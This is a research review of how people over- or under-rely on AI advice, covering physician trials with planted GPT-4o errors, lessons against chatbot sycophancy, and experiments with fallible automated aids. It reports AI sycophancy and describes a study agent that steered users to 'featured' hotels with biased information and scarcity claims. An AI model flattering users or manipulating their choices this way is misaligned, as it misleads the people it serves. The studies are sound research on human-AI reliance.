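A much longer course did not prevent doctors from doing worse when the AI was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

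The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to have access to the unaltered recommendations and the other half to a version with errors planted in three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors.

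Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). The first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

Both groups had already taken the training, because *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, listed on FindATrial, required at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice for entry. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained doctors, but without an untrained group it cannot show how much the training helped. Untrained doctors might have scored 60% with the same planted errors, which would mean the training helped a lot, or they might have scored the same 73%. A later trial,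 *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also enrolled only AI-trained physicians.

It is also hard to tell how much the errors misled the doctors. A doctor who spots and ignores a wrong recommendation must still find the diagnosis without the help a correct one would have given her, and she will sometimes fail. Most of Puppart and Aru's students failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one from ChatGPT. So even doctors who caught every error might have scored lower in the group with planted errors. The study would have needed a third group without AI to separate the loss of help from the harm done by wrong advice.

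However, the averages understate the effect of the errors, because only half the cases in that group contained them. If both groups did equally well with sound advice, and the cases were equally hard, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that wrong information from any source would lower scores in the same way. A misleading note from a colleague might well have lowered them as much, but the trial did not test this. The AI's errors are just as harmful to patients either way, but the objection calls the label "automation bias" into question, because that term implies deference to a machine in particular. If doctors would follow a colleague's wrong note just as readily, lessons about how language models work may miss the problem, and practice in testing a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms may be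 more useful.

Trained doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan, in which 58 physicians worked through up to six cases after training in the use of language models. Those with access to a model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Again, everyone had taken the training, so the 29-point gap measures the value of the model and not of the course. But the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so they must have rejected, overlooked or misused a good deal of sound advice.

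Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied a lighter version of such training with 185 second-year medical students. The students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same.

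From these ratings, Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to distinguish helpful from harmful influence reliably. But the students rated how much the AI influenced them, not whether it helped, so a rating could be accurate even if the AI had misled the student. The 26 students whose accuracy fell are better evidence that harmful influence persisted after the lecture. Without a comparison group that skipped the lecture, we can't tell whether it prevented other mistakes.

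### Teaching people to ask differently

Language models tend to produce replies that agree with a view the user has stated, even when that view is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. When someone tells a chatbot what she thinks and treats its agreement as confirmation, the chatbot may only be repeating her mistake.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested a lesson on countering sycophancy with 60 adults who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items for an imaginary survival situation, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice after it, with a different situation each time. Everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that also mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned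 to counter sycophancy by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

GPT-4o was much less likely to repeat a participant's wrong item at the same place in the ranking in the group that got the specific lesson than in the other group (odds ratio 0.26, confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But the lesson did not reduce the share of participants' wrong items that reappeared somewhere in the advice, or make the final rankings more accurate. This makes sense, because an item that doesn't belong on the list is still wrong if the model moves it from second place to fourth. Koyuturk and colleagues also found that final rankings were worse when more of the participant's errors had carried over into the advice.

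The specially trained group had started well above the other on a related measure, how closely the model's ordering of wrong items followed the participant's. Part of the group's later decline may therefore have been a return to normal. Both groups had already heard about sycophancy in the first video, so the experiment tests only what the more specific advice added, not the effect of that video.

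Lessons in prompting mainly change the answers a person gets. Judging those answers is a different skill and may be harder to teach. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) reports that demonstrations and extra time helped students doing data-science homework write clearer prompts, but they still found it difficult to evaluate the output. Technical experience was the strongest predictor of how well they did.

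### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried to change people's judgement by having them act as a model in training. In their tutorial, LLMimic, which takes about 15 minutes, players first choose the most likely next piece of text, as a model does in the first stage of its training. They then answer questions by imitating sample answers, and finally choose the one of two acceptable answers that a scoring system rates higher. Their score changes with each choice. In some examples, players produce messages that encourage weight loss and learn how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

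The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play LLMimic or watch a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped book a hotel while favoring certain "featured" hotels. No real money changed hands, but the researchers told participants to act as if it would.

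LLMimic made people harder to persuade. The odds that an agent succeeded were 42% lower among players than among those who had watched the video, though the confidence interval runs from 65% lower to only 4% lower. But as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments on political persuasion, resistance does not by itself show good judgement. Players were less likely to comply in all three situations, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, even when it is legitimate.

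They still see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, players pledged more than the others to the charity ($72 versus $63) and less to the agent without a cause ($43 versus $61). But the pledges cost nothing, and these averages leave out everyone who refused, even though the tutorial affected who refused.

Players rated the hotel agent as more truthful than the other participants did. Fan and colleagues treat this as encouraging because they had classed the hotel situation as ethical. But the agent was steering people towards featured hotels, and the researchers' analysis of its messages found that it relied most on biased information and claims of scarcity. The higher rating could equally mean that players missed this. Players also spent longer with the agent, 9.5 minutes against 7.0, which may mean they examined the options more carefully.

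The tutorial also raised players' ratings of their own AI literacy, to 55 points compared with 51 in the video group, on a scale that ends at 70. The data do not show that understanding AI better helped them resist persuasion. Neither self-rated literacy nor trust in AI predicted who gave in, and trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. In France, Clerc and colleagues likewise found practically no correlation between pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI and their final scores (r = 0.01). A course may therefore change how well informed people feel without changing their decisions, or the reverse.

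Employers in the European Union have a legal reason to care about this. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. Since 27 July 2026, they must instead take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). The new wording, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The law also prescribes no standard course or certificate, according to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

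### What people practised

Some teaching may even increase reliance on AI where that reliance does harm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with management consultants, some of whom wrote a memo advising a company on a course of action, using interview comments and financial data. The researchers chose a problem on which GPT-4, then a leading model, was likely to give the wrong recommendation. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it.

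MIT Sloan reported that consultants with GPT-4 alone did 13 percentage points worse than those with no AI. Consultants who had also received the overview did 24 points worse than those with no AI. Unlike the trial of planted errors, this experiment compared a trained and an untrained group using the same AI, and the trained group did worse.

Dell'Acqua's explanation was that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". That could account for the harm in both AI groups, but not for the extra 11 points. Perhaps the overview made consultants more confident in the results, or led them to use GPT-4 more. Heavier use might have helped on a problem that GPT-4 could solve. The experiment is more than three years old, and current models might well give the right recommendation. It is still a reason not to assume that people become more vigilant as they learn to use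 AI.

Course length does not seem to predict whether a course changed behaviour. LLMimic took 15 minutes and the French workshop two hours, while the effect of the doctors' 20-hour course is unknown. What people practised looks like a better predictor. The French pupils practised judging prompts and replies and following up on poor ones, and two days later they did more of this in a subject they had not practised. LLMimic players had handled persuasive messages before an agent tried to persuade them. But the consultants received guidance on using GPT-4, and Puppart and Aru's students only read about ChatGPT's failures. Neither group seems to have practised deciding whether a particular answer was wrong.

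This pattern comes from a handful of courses that differ in many other ways. To test it, researchers could randomly assign people to two courses of equal length, one with practice in judging answers and one with explanation alone.

The French workshop also gave pupils something specific to look for. A pupil can notice that a prompt leaves out half of the problem without knowing how to solve it. This probably helps pupils doubt selectively more than a general warning that ChatGPT sometimes fails at puzzles. But it helps only with errors caused by a poor prompt. When a complete prompt produces a wrong reply, the pupil needs some other sign of the error, or enough knowledge of the subject to spot it.

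## Does practising with a system that fails work better than being warned?

The French workshop combined explanation with practice, so we can't tell which helped. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology separated the two in experiments with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They warned every participant that the aid could fail but let only some of them see it fail early on, so a difference between the groups shows what the experience added. These experiments predate chatbots, and most of the participants were engineering students. But unlike in the chatbot experiments, the researchers recorded which information people looked at before accepting an answer.

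### A spacecraft with a fallible assistant

The Berlin task simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft. Subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within set limits, but occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. The aid then raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis with the steps for a repair. The participant decides whether to accept the diagnosis. Meanwhile, she has to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears. These extra jobs compete for her attention, which makes complacency more likely.

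The participant can always check the aid's work by using tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values to find a fault or test a diagnosis herself. The program hides each reading until she clicks on it, then shows it for only ten seconds. It also logs her clicks, so researchers can see what she opened and when.

The clicks measure two kinds of vigilance. When she opens readings while no alarm is showing, she is guarding against faults the aid may have missed, and when she opens them after an alarm, she is testing the diagnosis. To measure complacency, the researchers worked out in advance which readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis, then calculated what share of those she had opened.

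### People learn about the function they saw fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 24 students, one of whom they excluded for not following instructions. On the first day, the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand. On the second, they learned to use a diagnostic aid, and the researchers told them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid handled all ten training faults correctly, while for the other half it raised no alarm for two of them. The experimenter gave feedback after each round of training to make sure these students knew about both misses.

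Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. It handled the rest correctly.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault, with no alarm showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm in time | 80% | 18% |
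| Failed to notice the second missed alarm in time | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to test a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms in training looked at the system more often while it was quiet, and far more of them noticed the first fault that the aid missed. The groups were tiny, with the 18% representing two people out of eleven and the 80% apparently eight out of ten. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01).

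At the second missed alarm, the gap had almost disappeared. The students who had only been warned had by then experienced one miss in the test, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the others had from two misses in training. So the practice may only have brought forward a lesson that people would have learned from their first real failure. Learning it early is valuable in a cockpit or a hospital, where the first failure may cause an accident, and less so where mistakes do little harm. The second miss also came only three faults after the first, so the students without practice may still have been unusually alert.

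Missed alarms in training made no visible difference to how people treated diagnoses. Both groups opened the same share of the relevant readings, and about three quarters of each group followed the wrong diagnosis. The second comparison is weaker evidence because everyone had met at least two missed alarms before the wrong diagnosis appeared. The groups also did not differ in their checking of the first nine diagnoses, which is better evidence because the aid had not yet failed in the test.

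Bahner and colleagues compare these results with an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training rather than failing to detect faults. Students who had experienced these errors later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. In an exploratory analysis, however, they did not look at the readings more often when no alarm was showing.

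Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn to doubt the function they saw fail but go on trusting the same aid's other function. With about a dozen people in each group, neither experiment could rule out a modest spread of distrust between functions. Muir and Moray did find such a spread in the 1990s.

This kind of learning is more specific than general suspicion, as Lee and See required of calibrated trust, since someone who has seen only the alarm fail has no direct evidence against the diagnoses. But it also left most of the students unprepared for a failure that the warning had covered in general terms. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include a failure of every function, which is harder to do with a chatbot that answers questions about law, cookery and arithmetic than with an aid that has two functions. Someone who has caught the chatbot inventing a court case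 may still trust its arithmetic.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, also found that people respond to the kind of error a system makes. They had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-warning aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. In research on warning systems, "compliance" means acting on an alarm, and "reliance", in a narrower sense than usual, means taking no precautions while the system is silent. Participants complied more with the aid prone to misses and relied more on the one prone to false alarms.

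This behaviour is sensible, because it is worth responding to alarms from an aid that rarely raises false ones, but risky to rely on the silence of an aid that often misses collisions. Earlier experiments had found a similar asymmetry, but people may simply have been reacting to whichever errors were easier to notice. Jackson and colleagues made misses and false alarms equally noticeable and still found the difference. Trust ratings fell by similar amounts with both aids, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed this difference.

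In the drone study and the Berlin experiments, people learned which type of output to doubt. That improves their decisions to the extent that errors are concentrated in that type. None of this work shows that people could tell a true alarm from a false one.

### The effect of one early failure

A single wrong diagnosis can affect how people check an aid over the next two hours. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 88 engineering students a more automated version of the aid, which carried out the whole repair once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. All the students had again been told that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. For half of them, its first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. The students then received either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows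 how many made a commission error by accepting this last diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the last one | No earlier failure | One wrong diagnosis at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| All students | 9 of 44 (20.5%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Overall, students who had experienced an early failure were much less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.03), but it rests on only eleven errors. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives p = 0.049. The reduction in risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 95% (95% confidence interval).

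The benefit also came almost entirely from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses. Among those who had seen twenty, the two groups differed by one person. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, and there were too few errors to tell whether the protection had faded or was still there at the end of the longer session.

The clicks provide better evidence of a lasting change. In the two groups with the longer session, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to confirm correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap did not change significantly over the four half-hour blocks. Despite the extra checking, the two groups took about the same time to decide.

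Trust fell sharply after the early failure and was still visibly lower after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly, and Manzey and colleagues estimate that about twenty correct diagnoses made up for one wrong one. In the group without an early failure, trust rose during the first three blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level when the aid failed. A second failure reduced trust less than a first one. Someone who looked only at the trust ratings would have concluded that the effect of the early failure was wearing off, although the students who had experienced it were still checking almost everything.

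The 97.4% and 92.0% both refer to correct diagnoses, so the early failure led people to check right answers more carefully too. Their doubt was not selective, but checking every diagnosis makes sense in this task because a check takes a few clicks and usually settles the question. Checking also didn't seem to make people reject good advice. In another experiment in the same paper by Manzey and colleagues, students with an aid repaired close to 100% of the faults correctly when its diagnosis was right.

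Practice with a failing system therefore taught people to look at the readings, and the readings showed them which diagnoses were wrong. This works only if the readings contradict a wrong diagnosis and the person can interpret them. *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's earlier report of the same experiment, says that students practised diagnosing faults without the aid for about four hours and had to pass a test the next day. Most chatbot users have no such preparation, so an early failure might only make them suspicious.

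### Looking without seeing

Checking does not always protect people, even when they look at the right information. In the other experiment in their paper, Manzey and colleagues assigned 14 students to diagnose faults by hand and 42 to work with one of three aids, which differed in how much of the repair they carried out. The students with an aid had heard the usual warning but had never seen the aid fail. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. The proportion who did so did not differ significantly between the three aids.

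Of the 14 students who worked by hand, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not hard to find, and most of the errors came from the wrong advice. The trial of planted errors among doctors in Pakistan lacked this comparison.

Seven of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened them all, including figures that contradicted the diagnosis, but still confirmed it.

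Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they had noticed that something didn't fit, while students who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it were still checking the readings but had stopped paying attention to what they saw. They call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

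They tested the idea in the experiment with 88 students by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis and asking what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but could give no clear reason for accepting it. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall the readings correctly.

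This evidence comes from very few people. The students also answered after they had accepted the diagnosis, so some may have taken in the figure and then misremembered it in a way that fitted their decision. However, the reading times in the other experiment also suggest inattention. If people were inattentive, a record of what they open will overstate their vigilance, because it will include users who click on a chatbot's sources but don't take in what they read.

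Drivers can also watch a danger without acting on it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car with highly reliable automation. After about 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility prevented 21 of 76 drivers from crashing while looking straight at the object.

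The paper attributes the crashes to drivers not understanding that they needed to act. A driver could see the obstacle and still expect the car to brake, whereas the Berlin students seem not to have taken in the contradictory reading. The crash rate shows that instructions were not enough, but it doesn't show whether they helped, since more drivers might have crashed without them.

Encountering a car's limits seems to change how people supervise it. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* compared two studies in which people repeatedly used partly automated cars. In the study where the system sometimes reached its limits and the driver had to take over, drivers trusted the system less, monitored the road better and took fewer long glances away from the road. Their total time looking away was similar to that of drivers in the other study. The improvement may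 not come only from learning that the system is fallible, because taking over also kept drivers more involved in the driving. Other differences between the two studies may also have contributed.

### Two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues explain their results with two feedback loops. In the first, good advice from the aid makes the person trust it more and check it less. Since the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, and the effort she saves encourages her to check even less. In the second, a failure lowers her trust and she checks more. They expected the second loop to be much stronger, so that one failure would outweigh many successes.

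The trust ratings fit both loops, since trust rose slowly while the aid was right and fell quickly when it was wrong. The students' behaviour supports only the loop that begins with a failure. Students who had not met an early failure did not significantly reduce their checking over the two hours of the longer session. People were also no more likely to follow the last, wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones, although growing carelessness would have made them so. The error rate was 13.6% after twenty correct diagnoses and 27.3% after five.

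In the experiment with three aids, students opened fewer readings over time, but they skipped those that were useful but not necessary and still opened about 93.5% of the necessary ones. That looks more like efficiency than complacency. Good advice may have made them pay less attention to the readings they did open, which a count of clicks would not show. Two hours may also be too short for carelessness to develop. Manzey and colleagues note that at work such effects usually build up over months and years.

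If both loops are real, highly reliable systems create a problem for training, because people can skip checks for long periods without harm and see few failures that would correct the habit. Deliberate failures in training could supply that experience. Training with a flawless system might even weaken a warning, because people hear that the aid can fail and then watch it succeed every time. This may be one reason the warning alone did so little for the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, who had just seen the aid handle ten faults correctly. Nobody in that experiment received the warning without any practice, so the idea remains untested.

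### Can instruction reduce automation bias after all?

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier tested whether several kinds of instruction could prevent it in research for NASA. Students performed simplified flight tasks on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point.

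The first study in Skitka's *Automation* had 80 students. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Over 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for another six. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. They still missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events on average, while students without an aid missed 0.2 of the same events. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong directions.

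These students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. Vicente and Matute's participants also did not overrate their AI. However, the students who thought the aid gave wrong directions more often made fewer errors of both kinds. Their doubts may have made them more careful, or careful students may have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

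In a second study, 144 students worked alone or in pairs and received one of three sets of instructions. The first group was told they could check the aid's directions against the gauges and map. The second was told they had to check every direction. The third was told the same as the second and also received an explanation of automation bias, including the difference between omission and commission errors and how to avoid each. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every direction.

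The explanation reduced commission errors. Students who received it followed 2.59 of six wrong directions on average, compared with 3.84 for those who learned that they could check and 3.31 for those who learned that they must. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member made a significant difference. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and none of the measures reduced them significantly.

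Skitka concludes that the explanation helped and the order to check did not. The averages and the spread of scores support the first part, since the gap between 3.84 and 2.59 is too large to put down to chance. But the gap between 3.31 and 2.59 could be due to chance (a simple comparison gives p of about 0.14), so it is uncertain how much the explanation added to the order that came with it.

One possible reason that instruction reduces commission errors but not omission errors is that a direction on the screen reminds people to check it, while nothing reminds them to look for an event the aid has failed to announce. The Berlin students who had experienced missed alarms looked at the readings more often when nothing was happening, and most of them noticed the next miss. This is the clearest sign that practice can achieve something explanation does not. But the evidence comes from different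 tasks, and none of these experiments compared Skitka's explanation with practice on a failing system.

In these studies, training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it, so the 2010 review's verdict that training cannot prevent it is right only if "prevent" means "eliminate". Explanation together with the order to check reduced commission errors by about a third in Skitka's study, and an early failure cut them from 20.5% to 4.5% in Berlin. But students who had heard the full explanation still followed more than 40% of the wrong directions, and two of the Berlin students who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start still accepted one at the end. Manzey co-authored both the review and the Berlin study. In the first report of that study, also published in 2010, Reichenbach and colleagues suggested that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure to automation bias.

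The review's other claim, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, fits the Berlin results better. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, both groups practised with the aid for an hour. Most of those who practised with a flawless aid missed its first failure, while most of those who had seen the aid miss two alarms during practice noticed the failure.

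## What do people learn from errors they meet in ordinary use?

In the Berlin experiments, researchers decided when the aid would fail. Most people who use AI instead see right and wrong answers in no particular order and form their own opinion of the system. Researchers imitate this by showing people a series of AI answers and recording how their bets, beliefs or choices change. The imitation is imperfect because participants usually learn after each answer whether the AI was right, while chatbot users often never find out.

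### A few confident mistakes

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants played a betting game. They saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI and a figure for the AI's confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had won or lost. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not know the answers or look them up and had to rely on the confidence figure.

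On normal questions, the AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer with confidence above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of these questions correctly. A control group saw only normal questions. Another group saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers with confidence of 70% or more, then 45 more normal questions.

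The group that saw the confident mistakes bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and its bets stayed lower after the mistakes stopped. It also judged fewer answers correctly (78% compared with 89%). If these averages cover all 60 questions, the five misleading ones could account for up to eight points of the 11-point gap in accuracy, since almost anyone would misjudge them. A further experiment, which varied the number of confident mistakes, gives better evidence of lasting effects because the researchers reported the last 20 questions separately.

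| Confident mistakes | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgements, last 20 questions | Earned per question after the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

One mistake did not lower bets significantly, but three did. Mistakes beyond the fifth did not lower them further. By the last 20 questions, most groups judged answers nearly as well as the control group but still bet less.

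The researchers treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants bet on their own verdict, which could be that the AI was wrong. A low bet therefore suggests that someone doubted her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, not that she had become more willing to reject them. This caution cost participants money. Wins and losses were equally large, so someone who judged 90% of answers correctly would have earned an average of 0.8 cents for every extra cent she staked.

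Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested the opposite fault, in which the AI gave five correct answers with only 10% to 40% confidence. Bets fell much less than after confident mistakes, but participants' later earnings were almost as low, at 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0 after confident mistakes and 5.2 in the control group.

### Is the reaction in proportion?

To say whether people react too much or too little to an error, researchers need a standard. They usually take it from Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose someone expects an AI to be right with probability p, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen S answers. After c right answers and f wrong ones, she should expect it to be right with probability

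(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

If she starts out expecting 80% of answers to be right, as firmly as if she had already seen ten, one wrong answer should lower her expectation to 73%, and one right answer should raise it only to 82%. The error should have the larger effect because it surprises her more. To return to her starting expectation, p, after one error, she needs p/(1 − p) right answers, which is four if she began at 80% and about twenty if she began at 95%. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about twenty correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one, which may have been quite reasonable if people had expected the aid to be right about 95% of the time. The comparison is rough, since ratings of trust are not probabilities.

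The low bets also look more reasonable by this standard. Someone who had expected highly confident answers to be right 95% of the time would need to see 95 correct ones to make up for five confident mistakes. Only about a dozen of the remaining 45 questions had correct answers given with at least 70% confidence. Participants also could not know that the confident mistakes would not return.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) directly compared people's beliefs with the formula. In the study, 240 American adults did three tasks with a simulated AI, which was right on 30% of the items when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day of travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. For each of the ten items in a task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct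 answer and said how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers estimated how firmly each person held their belief by asking beforehand how one right or one wrong answer would change it.

Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the formula required. The firmness came from their own forecasts, so, roughly, they changed their minds half as much as they had said they would.

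That average could arise because everyone moves their belief halfway after each answer, or because half the responses move the whole way and the rest stay put. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), by the same researchers, reanalysed the 7,200 trials to tell these apart. In 67.3% of trials, the stated belief did not change by even one point. When it did change, the movement was about 95% of what the formula required.

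The reanalysis separates individual reports, not kinds of people, so it doesn't show that some people learn almost perfectly and others not at all. Participants whose belief stayed the same throughout one task often changed it in another. The 95% probably also overstates how well people learned, because the researchers calculated it after removing every unchanged report, including those where a change was called for. An unchanged report doesn't prove that the person learned nothing, since she may have revised her opinion by two points and not bothered to move the slider.

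Participants who never changed their stated belief in all 30 trials had seen outcomes just as surprising as the others had. A few may have had little reason to change, but that doesn't explain the general pattern. By the end of a task, their beliefs were off by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for everyone else. Scores on an AI literacy questionnaire did not predict who would never change their belief, though in the original analysis, people with higher scores started out expecting more of the AI.

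The reanalysis also found that people were slightly more sensitive to errors than to right answers. When outcomes were equally surprising, the odds that a belief changed were about 12% lower after a right answer than after a wrong one. Biswas and colleagues caution that this may be partly because some people were already near the top of the scale and had no room to go higher.

If most errors have no visible effect on what people believe, meeting more of them may be an inefficient way to learn. Biswas and colleagues suggest that a running summary of the AI's results might help, but they did not test one. Participants in this experiment also decided whether to use the AI before they saw its answer, so they could at best learn which tasks to give it, not which answers to doubt.

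### Do easy mistakes count for more?

People may also react to the kind of mistake an AI makes. If a chatbot fails at long division, many would hesitate to ask it about calculus. This makes sense with a person. Suppose a good mathematics student fails 2% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 20% and 80%. A failure on an easy problem is then ten times as likely to come from the weak student, but a failure on a hard problem is only twice as likely to. The easy failure is therefore much stronger evidence of low ability, which makes failures on other problems more likely too.

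This reasoning holds only if whatever is hard for one student is hard for the other. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested an August 2023 version of ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, against 67% for adults recruited online, but it failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard, so its failure on an easy problem was no stronger evidence of low ability than any other failure.

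People nevertheless judged ChatGPT much as they would judge a student. They expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. In another part of the experiment, they saw it succeed or fail on one problem, then estimated its chance of solving a different, hard one. Their estimates fell about five percentage points further after it failed an easy problem, which 9% of people got wrong, than after it failed a hard one, which 77% got wrong. Difficulty seemed to matter even more for successes. Solving a hard problem raised estimates about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

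Dreyfuss and Raux found a larger effect with Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice to parents. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install it is useless, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. The researchers split about 900 parents and expectant parents into two groups and showed each group real answers of one kind, which other parents had rated as equally unhelpful. Under the registered plan, *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings* (Raux, 2024), both groups would also see the same set of useful answers.

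The strange mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Few people in either group went on to use Dewey (1.3% after strange mistakes and 3.3% after understandable ones). Parents rated most of Dewey's answers very useful, so some people may have turned down good advice because the chatbot's mistakes looked odd.

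Whether people should discount easy mistakes depends on the system. The ordinary inference is sound if an AI fails more often on problems that are harder for humans. The ChatGPT of 2023 is long out of date, so the answer now depends on whether the errors current models still make become more common as the tasks people give them get harder for humans.

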